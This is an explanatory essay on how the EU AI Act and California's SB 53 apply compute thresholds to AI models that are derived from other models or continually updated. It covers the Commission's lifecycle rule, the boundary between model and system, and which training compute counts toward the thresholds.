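# Regulating AI Models That Are Derived from Other Models or Continually Updated

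## How AI models are built, changed and brought under regulation

The European Union and California both have laws that place duties on developers of advanced artificial intelligence models. Under both laws, whether a model is covered depends mainly on its training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that the developer's computers carried out to train it. This test is easy to apply when one company trains a model, releases it and never changes it. Many models, however, are derivative or continually developed. A company makes a derivative model from an existing one by changing or combining its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or by training on its outputs. A continually developed model is one that its developer keeps training and altering after release, with or without a new version name. In these cases it is uncertain what counts as one model, whose computation belongs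 in the total, who is responsible for the result, and when somebody has to assess its safety again.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In California, the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

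### Training a model and changing it

A model of this kind is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Large models have billions of weights in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training gradually adjusts the weights using data.

Building an AI model normally begins with pre-training, a long training run on a large and varied body of data that gives the model its general abilities. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly after each error.

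Developers then alter the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset, such as a set of legal documents or examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. When the scoring relies on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

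In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model acquires some of the existing model's abilities. The new model may be far smaller, and its developer may never have had access to the existing model's weights.

Some changes need hardly any computation. Quantisation stores each weight with less numerical precision, so the model uses less memory and runs on cheaper machines, often with little loss of quality. Weight merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and can produce a model with some of the strengths of each.

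A company can also change what a product does without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the instructions that accompany every request, connect the model to a search engine, or place it inside a program that calls it many times in a row. The product may become much more capable while the model and its training computation stay the same. Lawyers and engineers often distinguish between a "model" and a "system" to mark this boundary. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the weights and source code as the model and everything around them as the system, but they note that no common definition exists.

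### Counting the computation

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP total measures an amount of work, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.

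For many large language models a short formula gives a good approximation of the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The factor of 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

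Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that was standard for AI training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. The training run would therefore need about 33,000 of these chips for a week, and longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

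Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a larger total than a big one. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23. Only the smaller model exceeds the 10^23 mark, which is one of the EU's thresholds.

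### Why lawmakers chose it

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to sort models by the danger they pose, but no one can measure that directly, especially before a model exists. Heim and Koessler compared alternative measures. Capability tests require a trained model and are hard to do well. The number of users is unknown until after release. Training computation is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as the cloud companies that supply the chips can verify it without seeing a developer's proprietary details. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Developers can't easily evade the threshold either, because using less computation produces a weaker model, other things being equal.

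Timing is probably the most important of these advantages for a regulator, which can learn of a powerful model while it is still in training. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model passes the higher EU threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate whether a model will pass the threshold before the large pre-training run starts, because they have to plan and allocate the computing capacity by then anyway.

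The link between computation and ability rests on scaling laws. As developers increase computation together with parameters and data, a model's average error on text it has not seen before falls fairly regularly. Practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that, during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, since dangerous tasks also tend to be ones that a model either completes or fails.

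The Commission itself calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One reason is that better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. One estimate in the law-journal article is that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training computation every nine months. If that pace held for three years, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23.

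Changes made after pre-training, including those that produce derivative models, further weaken the link between training computation and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such changes can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. But when they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the computation used in pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Two models with nearly the same total computation could therefore differ greatly in capability.

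For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using computation only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU and California largely follow this pattern, since most of the duties they attach to their thresholds concern information, assessment and reporting.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

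The EU entries in the table follow the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the California entry follows the text of SB 53.

| Threshold | What it identifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | EU: general-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; give information to firms that build the model into products; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
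| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | All of the duties above, and: notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack |
| More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | California: frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from internal use |

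Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties in the first row and from the duty to appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

The 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be a general-purpose AI model in the EU but would not be subject to the systemic-risk rules. It would need about 1.6 times as much computation to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 16 times as much to become a frontier model in California.

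The numbers differ in legal force. The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can fall inside it.

The AI Act itself contains the 10^25 figure, as a presumption that a provider may try to rebut by showing, for example, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Safeguards are not enough to rebut it, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's statute includes 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model and has no comparable procedure for exceptions. The same figure appeared earlier in a US executive order of October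 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation from a developer above the revenue threshold.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although the AI Act lets it adjust the threshold. The California Legislature instead required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

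### Several makers and no final version

Adjusting the number would not help with a model that has several makers. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. A second company fine-tunes them on medical texts. A hobbyist merges the result with another version that a university has fine-tuned for programming, and someone else quantises the merged model and puts it online. A hospital that downloads this last version receives weights that no single party produced. The original developer did nearly all the training but has no control over the later changes. The others may not know how much computation or what data went into the original.

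The EU calls these later parties downstream modifiers, meaning people or organisations that alter a model and are neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change is significant, which it judges roughly by whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. None of the steps in the example would come near that threshold.

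A model may also have no final version. Suppose the developer keeps the same model's weights private, sells access to it online and continues to train it. By the 6PD formula, each additional trillion tokens adds 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Month | Further training | Name | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (first release) | Version 1 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| March | 3 trillion tokens | Version 1.1 | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
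| June | 4 trillion tokens | Version 1.1, name unchanged | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| October | 3 trillion tokens | Version 2 | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP |

If all of this counts as one model, it passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold in October, but if each release counts as a new model and only its own training is counted, none of them does. The October update that crosses the threshold is no larger than the one in March. Version names don't reliably show when a model has changed substantially, because the largest update of the year was released without one. Computation was an attractive measure because it gave early warning, but that advantage is weaker here, since in January the developer may not have planned the October training and so had no reason to notify anyone. For this reason, the European Commission asks providers to keep monitoring their totals after release, and it concedes that iterative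 development "makes it difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle".

These difficulties can also occur together in one product. If the developer had let a customer fine-tune and keep a copy of the March version, the customer could still be using that copy in October. The copy would lack any corrections made in later training, and any safety tests the developer had run since then would not have covered it.

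## When a changed model counts as a new model

The developer in the last example trained one set of weights from January to October and released it four times under three names. The AI Act attaches duties to each model that a provider places on the market, but it contains no test for whether this developer had one model or several. In recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, the EU's lawmakers accepted that modification or fine-tuning can turn existing models "into new models". In recitals 114 and 115, however, they expected providers of models with systemic risk to manage risks and security over a model's entire lifecycle, which assumes that a model can change and still be the same model.

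The European Commission enforces these rules, so it had to decide how to interpret them. Within three months in 2025, it gave two different interpretations for developers that change their own models.

### The April draft and the July guidelines

The European Commission's first position, in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, was that different stages of a model's development are not different models. This set of questions and answers, which predates both documents, applies recital 97 only to other companies that fine-tune a model.

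In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, proposed something more complicated. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* separated "distinct models" from mere "model versions". A developer that carried out another large pre-training run would have a distinct model. A developer that modified its existing model heavily enough would have one too, and the draft set two limits for this:

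- For the duties of all providers, such as documentation, the limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. This was a third of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the Commission then proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose.
- For the systemic-risk duties, the limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. Above it, the Commission would presume a significant change in systemic risk.

By the 6PD formula, the 70-billion-parameter model would reach the lower limit after 7 or 8 billion tokens of further training, about 0.05% of its original training data. A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach it after only half a billion tokens, because each token takes more computation in a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 7 trillion tokens to reach the higher limit, about half its original training data. Many ordinary updates would therefore have created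 a new model for documentation but not for risk assessment.

The AI Office warned that this part of the draft, especially its focus on the large pre-training run, was likely to change. In its final guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission kept that focus but dropped the two limits. A model's lifecycle now begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model after that, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission defines the large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow.

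In a later list of frequently asked questions, the European Commission explained why it treats every version that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. Developers often make small changes to a model that is already on the market, but they also carry out larger retraining and sell the result under a new name, and people then call it a new model. The Commission could not yet find a good boundary between changes that matter and those that do not, so it applies this rule "for now" to provide legal certainty.

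This reading gives recital 97 a smaller role. In the July guidelines, the Commission cites the recital only for changes made by other companies, to which it applies a separate test. But the recital's wording does not limit it to other companies, and in April the Commission had applied it to a provider's own changes. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which could interpret the Act differently.

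The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date, while BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a summary by a University of Trento scholar, gives November 2025 as the adoption date. Both dates are probably right, because the Commission approved the content of a draft in July and seems to have formally adopted the guidelines once translations into the EU's 24 official languages were ready. BioDiritto's summary describes the same lifecycle rule and deadline for older models as the July text.

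According to the European Commission's updated *Frequently Asked Questions*, the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the deadline for older general-purpose models is still 2 August 2027. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology, experience and court rulings develop.

### What the lifecycle rule changes for a developer

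Under the April draft, a provider would have had to write separate technical documentation for each distinct model and update it for each new version. The developer in the example would have needed a new set in March, June and October, because each update used hundreds of times the lower limit. Under the July guidelines, it writes one set and keeps it up to date. The published summary of training content follows a similar pattern, and an AI Office template is to specify when the provider must revise it. Under either text, a single copyright policy could cover all of a provider's models.

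For models with systemic risk, the draft called for a separate risk assessment of each distinct model at suitable milestones, so a new version might have required another assessment. The European Commission now expects continuous assessment throughout a model's life. Providers can combine ongoing measures with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. An update therefore never restarts the process, and even small updates are not automatically exempt.

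A model can change legal class without becoming a new model. The example model became a model with systemic risk in October, when its running total of compute passed 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission has accepted a provider's rebuttal of the systemic-risk presumption, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse the decision. Retraining that made the model much more capable would presumably be such a change.

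The rule affects older models most. Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this extension throughout those models' lifecycle. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that this is important for models that their providers modify after August 2025.

Suppose one developer released a model in June 2025, spent most of 2026 improving it with reinforcement learning, and released the result in November 2026 under a new name. A competitor pre-trained its first model in the summer of 2025 and released it that October. The competitor had to comply from the day of release and has risked fines since August 2026. The first developer has until August 2027 to comply, even if its November release is much more capable than the competitor's model. The European Commission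 acknowledges that the transition period may still apply to a "release" happening now.

The extension may not help an outside company that makes similar changes. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that if a third party significantly changes an older model on or after 2 August 2025, the rules should apply to that party for the modified model. The law firm expects questions about how this will work in practice. On its reading, the same retraining could fall under the rules immediately or as late as 2027, depending on who did it.

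Providers of older models are also permanently excused from retraining a model or making it "unlearn" data where that is impossible, where information about the training data no longer exists, or where retrieving that information would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

### Arguments for and against one model per pre-training run

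The best argument for the Commission's reading is that treating all versions as one model counts their computation together and keeps the duty to assess risk in force across updates. If each substantial update were a new model, a developer could keep every release below a threshold, as in the earlier example. It could also stop addressing the risks it found in one version when it released the next.

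The reading also saves work, since most of the documentation for an updated model would repeat what the provider had already written. And developers can apply it fairly easily, because they know when they have started a large pre-training run. They would have much more trouble judging whether six months of small adjustments had amounted to a new model.

The most obvious objection to the lifecycle rule concerns the transition period. Until August 2027, a developer with an old model has a reason to keep retraining it, because a new pre-training run would bring immediate duties. The retrained model may have little in common with the one on sale in 2025. This treats competitors unequally and delays the rules for some models that may be among the most capable. But older models lose this advantage when the transition period ends.

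A more lasting problem is that the "large pre-training run" may become hard to identify. The Commission's definition depends on the run's purpose and on a "large amount" of data, without a numerical threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains the existing weights on another 15 trillion tokens of varied text, as many as the first time. This looks like a new large pre-training run because it is large and builds general capabilities, but it also looks like further development of the same model because it starts from finished weights. The guidelines do not specify which description applies. Their annex on counting computation mentions models that a developer creates from existing weights, which suggests that a new model need not be trained from scratch.

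Reinforcement learning could cause the opposite problem. If a developer spent more computation on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, and the model gained most of its useful abilities that way, the pre-training run would define the model's legal identity but account for only a small part of what it can do. Two products from the same pre-training run could then differ more than two products from separate runs, yet still legally count as one model.

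Outsiders also struggle to apply the rule. The European Commission concedes that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process. A hospital choosing between two products can't tell from their names whether one is a model from before August 2025, which its provider still has until 2027 to document. The AI Office can request the information, and in the guidelines it tells providers that haven't signed its code of practice to expect more such requests, including about modifications to their models.

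The Commission's reading seems better than its April draft, mainly because the lower limit in the draft would have made trivial updates count as new models. Its advantage over a rule with a sensible limit is less clear, and the Commission has not ruled out adopting such a rule later.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Besides changing a model's weights, a developer can change the instructions, tools and filters around them. In that case, it must first decide whether it has changed the model at all. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems but does not define the term "AI model" on its own. According to recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

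Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, tried to make this boundary usable. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Many of the official definitions derived from work at the OECD, which in 2019 described a model as a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 the OECD also used the word for almost any function that turns inputs into outputs.

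For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters together with the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A component belongs to the model only if it is a lasting part of the system and consists of trained parameters.

Standing instructions to the model are not part of it, because they are text. A database that the system searches for relevant documents and a setting that makes answers more or less random are also not part of the model. An adapter is part of the model. It is a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to an otherwise frozen model, where it adjusts the model's parameters, and it has no use alone. A safety filter is the hardest component to classify. Sun and colleagues say in one part of their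 paper that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of a model, but elsewhere they assign output filters to the system.

Companies don't observe the boundary consistently in their own publications. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, as its products came to include more than a bare model. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that a company selling a model bundled with other components is still the provider of a model. They also support a proposal that providers state in their documentation exactly where they consider the model to end.

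Sun and colleagues leave open when a change is large enough to create a new model. They argue that proposals to classify modifications by type, or to measure newness by behaviour, do not address the prior question of what the model is. They also recommend that lawmakers keep to technical usage and explicitly extend a law's scope if the technical term is too narrow. By that standard, the Commission can be criticised for applying the word "model" to a whole series of different weights. It could express the same idea more clearly with an explicit category for a family of versions.

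### Four test cases

The table applies the two Commission texts and the 2026 definition to four changes a developer might make to its own models. The paper does not work through all four, so some entries in its column come from applying its definition.

| Change | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines | Definition by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point release with 3 trillion more tokens | New model for documentation, same model for systemic-risk duties | Same model | The model has changed; whether it is new remains open |
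| Small model distilled from a large sibling | New model if it had its own large pre-training run; otherwise the two limits apply | Unclear, and depends on how the developer made it | Two models, each with its own weights and architecture |
| Merge of two models | Probably a version, since merging needs hardly any computation | Same model if both come from one pre-training run; unclear if they come from two | A changed set of weights; whether it is a new model remains open |
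| Unchanged model with new tools | Same model | Same model | Same model in a changed system |

The point release is the March update from the earlier example, which used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both Commission texts treat it as the same model for systemic-risk purposes, so they differ here only in paperwork. They would differ more if the developer spent 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The result would then be a new model for every purpose under the April draft, but still the model released in January under the July guidelines. The version number doesn't affect whether either release counts as a new model.

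Distilled models are harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 3 trillion tokens of its outputs to train a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12), or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the small model counts as the same model as the large one, the developer owes the full systemic-risk duties for a model that could run on a good laptop. If it counts as a separate model, its own training compute puts it just above the threshold for a general-purpose AI model, and only the basic duties apply unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

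The European Commission says that distillation, quantisation and merging are among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and gives this as a reason for its broad reading. BioDiritto accordingly lists distillation among the later developments that generally remain within one lifecycle. Yet a small model that learns general abilities from trillions of tokens seems to have had a large pre-training run of its own. The Commission also lets developers exclude the computation used for the parent model from a distilled model's total, which is hard to explain if the two are always one model. A small model trained from scratch therefore seems better treated as a separate model. A model made by removing some of the large model's weights and briefly training the rest on the large model's outputs would fit more easily into the existing lifecycle.

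Merging two models can make it unclear which earlier model the result continues. If a developer fine-tunes one pre-trained model separately for medicine and for programming and then averages the two sets of weights, everything descends from one pre-training run, and the July guidelines give a clear answer. If the two models come from different pre-training runs, the guidelines don't explain which model's lifecycle the merged model continues. This could matter for the transition date if one parent was on the market before August 2025 and the other was not. Merging also matters for the systemic-risk threshold, because the Commission wants the computation used to produce both sets of weights included. Two models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a merged model of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, although the merging itself would use almost no computation.

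Running two models side by side is different from merging them. Sun and colleagues count trained parts as one model if they work together on a single inference and none can perform it alone. Many large models consist of specialised "experts" and a trained component that selects among them for each token. Each of these is one model under this definition, but a product that forwards each question to one of two complete, independent models is a system containing two models.

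All three approaches treat an unchanged model with new tools as the same model, which can leave a large increase in risk unassessed. Suppose a model could only answer questions, and its developer then gives it a web browser, a payment account and the ability to run programs. The weights and training computation stay the same, but the product can now do far more damage. If the model is one with systemic risk, the provider's continuous assessment should cover the change, since the lifecycle includes the model's use as well as its development. The provider of a model below the threshold has no such duty. The European Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk, and has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision. Until it does so, the developer can make the change without any new systemic-risk assessment under the Act's rules for general-purpose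 models.

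## Adding up training compute over a model's life

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once the "cumulative" computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because the European Commission treats every version from one large pre-training run as the same model, the provider needs a single running total for all of them. It must also decide what to count. Besides adjusting a model's weights, developers use computation to generate training data, test the model, train other models that help train it, and run experiments that fail. Two honest companies could count the same project very differently, and a dishonest one could shift its work into categories that the law doesn't count.

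### What the EU counts

The Act defines the total only roughly. Under recital 111, it covers the computation used for whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, always including computation that directly updates the weights.

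Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If the data is not public, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including any samples the provider discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best.

Generating data can take more computation than training on it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. Their study is one of six by outside experts that informed the guidelines, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's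 science service. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but the attempts a language model makes during reinforcement learning are also private synthetic data, so the computation behind them presumably counts, even for failed attempts.

The total also includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer merges into a model or uses as a starting point. Erben and colleagues warned that simply adding these amounts can overstate a model's abilities, because combining ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each does not produce the abilities of one model trained with 10^26. They would count only the largest model's compute when several existing models are combined, but the Commission makes no such exception.

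They would count the base only once for merged models that share one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP into two versions, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP for each, and then merges them. The total is 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the base counts once and 1.26 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The annex doesn't address this case, but counting the base once seems right, since the developer trained it only once.

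Providers can leave out the computation they use for:

- training the parent model in distillation, often called the teacher;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them, including failed ones;
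- repeating calculations to save memory.

The first exclusion covers the compute used to train the teacher, but not the compute used to run it. The small model from the previous section has 8 billion parameters and learned from 3 trillion tokens of a larger model's output. Training it took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, so if the teacher is a dense model with 400 billion parameters, producing the training data took 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the data stays private, the small model's total is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 18 times the compute used to train it.

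If the developer publishes the dataset, however, the 2.4 × 10^24 no longer seems to count toward the total. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That justifies excluding data a company finds on the web, but not data it generated and published itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests closing this gap by exempting free, open resources in general but letting regulators count anything the same developer had released shortly before, for example within six months.

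For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the weights, which presumably reduces bookkeeping for smaller developers. The small model's provider therefore compares the narrower total, 1.4 × 10^23, with the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, and the broader total, 2.5 × 10^24, with the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

Providers can estimate the total from the model's design, as in the 6PD formula, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours at a rated 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, this gives about 10^23 FLOP. Operations count equally at any numerical precision.

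The estimate of training compute must be accurate to within 30 per cent in the provider's best judgement. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both results and use their geometric mean. The Commission lets providers choose one method, so a provider near a threshold can pick the one that gives the lower figure, although it must document its assumptions.

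Regulators also have few ways to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing regimes rely on developers' reports, with no independent technical way to confirm them or to find undisclosed training runs.

### California's shorter rule

SB 53 defines total training compute to include the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The law uses "foundation model" to mean a broadly trained, general-purpose model.

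SB 53's rule improves on that of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 and stayed outside the law. SB 53 counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model.

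SB 53 does not define "material". The law could be read as counting all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and requiring only other kinds of change to be material. But the phrase "other material modifications" could also imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count only when they are material. The second reading would make little difference to one large update but could exclude hundreds of small ones from the total.

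The table compares the two laws with the proposal by Casper and colleagues, who would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project.

| Computation used for | EU systemic-risk total | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private training data | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
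| Existing weights | Yes | Yes for an earlier model the developer modifies; merging not specified | Yes, unless they are free and open resources from others |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not specified | Yes, with the same exception |
| Training a reward model | No | Not specified | Yes, with the same exception |
| Evaluations | No | Not specified | Yes, unless they only reduce risks to society |
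| Failed experiments | No | Not specified | Yes |

Casper and colleagues want the exemption for risk reduction so that a threshold never discourages safety work. Developers would have to justify each use of it in a report that regulators could audit. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training often makes models more capable too, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission has no such exemption for training, so the compute used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests counts toward the model's total, though the amount is usually small.

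### Crossing the threshold after release

Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in the EU. The provider later improves the model with reinforcement learning that uses another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The two-week notification period may begin before the total reaches 10^25. The model crosses the threshold when the reinforcement learning is four-fifths complete, but the provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that this will happen. A provider that approved the whole run in advance knew at that point, while one that kept extending a smaller run because the results were good may have known only shortly before the crossing. The notification has to give the compute estimate to two significant figures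 and describe how the provider reached it.

The systemic-risk duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to comply while the European Commission considers the argument. Its case might be fairly good, because the model is only 5 per cent over the threshold and the Commission says it will consider the size of the excess, along with benchmark results. The Commission also expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time.

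The 30 per cent error margin makes it less meaningful to say exactly when the model crossed the threshold. For the original 8 × 10^24, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24, nearly as much as the entire update. The first release could therefore have already exceeded 10^25, even though the provider's estimate was acceptable.

A provider might also object that recital 111 mentions only computation "prior to deployment", and this reinforcement learning came after release. The objection is weak because the provider trained the improved version before deploying it. The Commission also asks providers to keep monitoring their totals after release, which further weakens the objection, though the Court of Justice could disagree.

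In California, the same model would be at about a tenth of the threshold. If a model used ten times as much training compute, with 8 × 10^25 operations before release and 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning afterward, the later training would make it a frontier model there.

### A total that can only rise

Neither law subtracts anything from the total, so a model that never stops training will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. Suppose the provider skips the large update and adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP every month to keep the model's knowledge current. Each update uses about 0.6 per cent of the original training compute. The model reaches 10^25 after 40 months, although it may be hardly more capable than when it was released. New training can erase older abilities, but the total still includes the compute used to train them.

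Meanwhile, other developers would have found better algorithms. If these kept halving the compute needed every nine months, a model trained 40 months later could match the original with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the old model would then have systemic-risk duties, even though the new one was equally capable.

A developer can reset the total to zero by starting a new model with a large pre-training run. It can use the old model as a teacher without counting that model's training compute, though it would still have to count the compute used to generate private training data. A developer that replaces its model every year or two may therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely, while one that keeps improving the same model will eventually cross it.

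Continuous training also makes it harder to decide when to notify the regulator. Erben and colleagues proposed doing so three to four weeks before training, again after training, and again once the model is final. A continually developed model would never be final, so the last notification would never happen. They acknowledge that what counts as a distinct training run becomes ambiguous when training is continuous.

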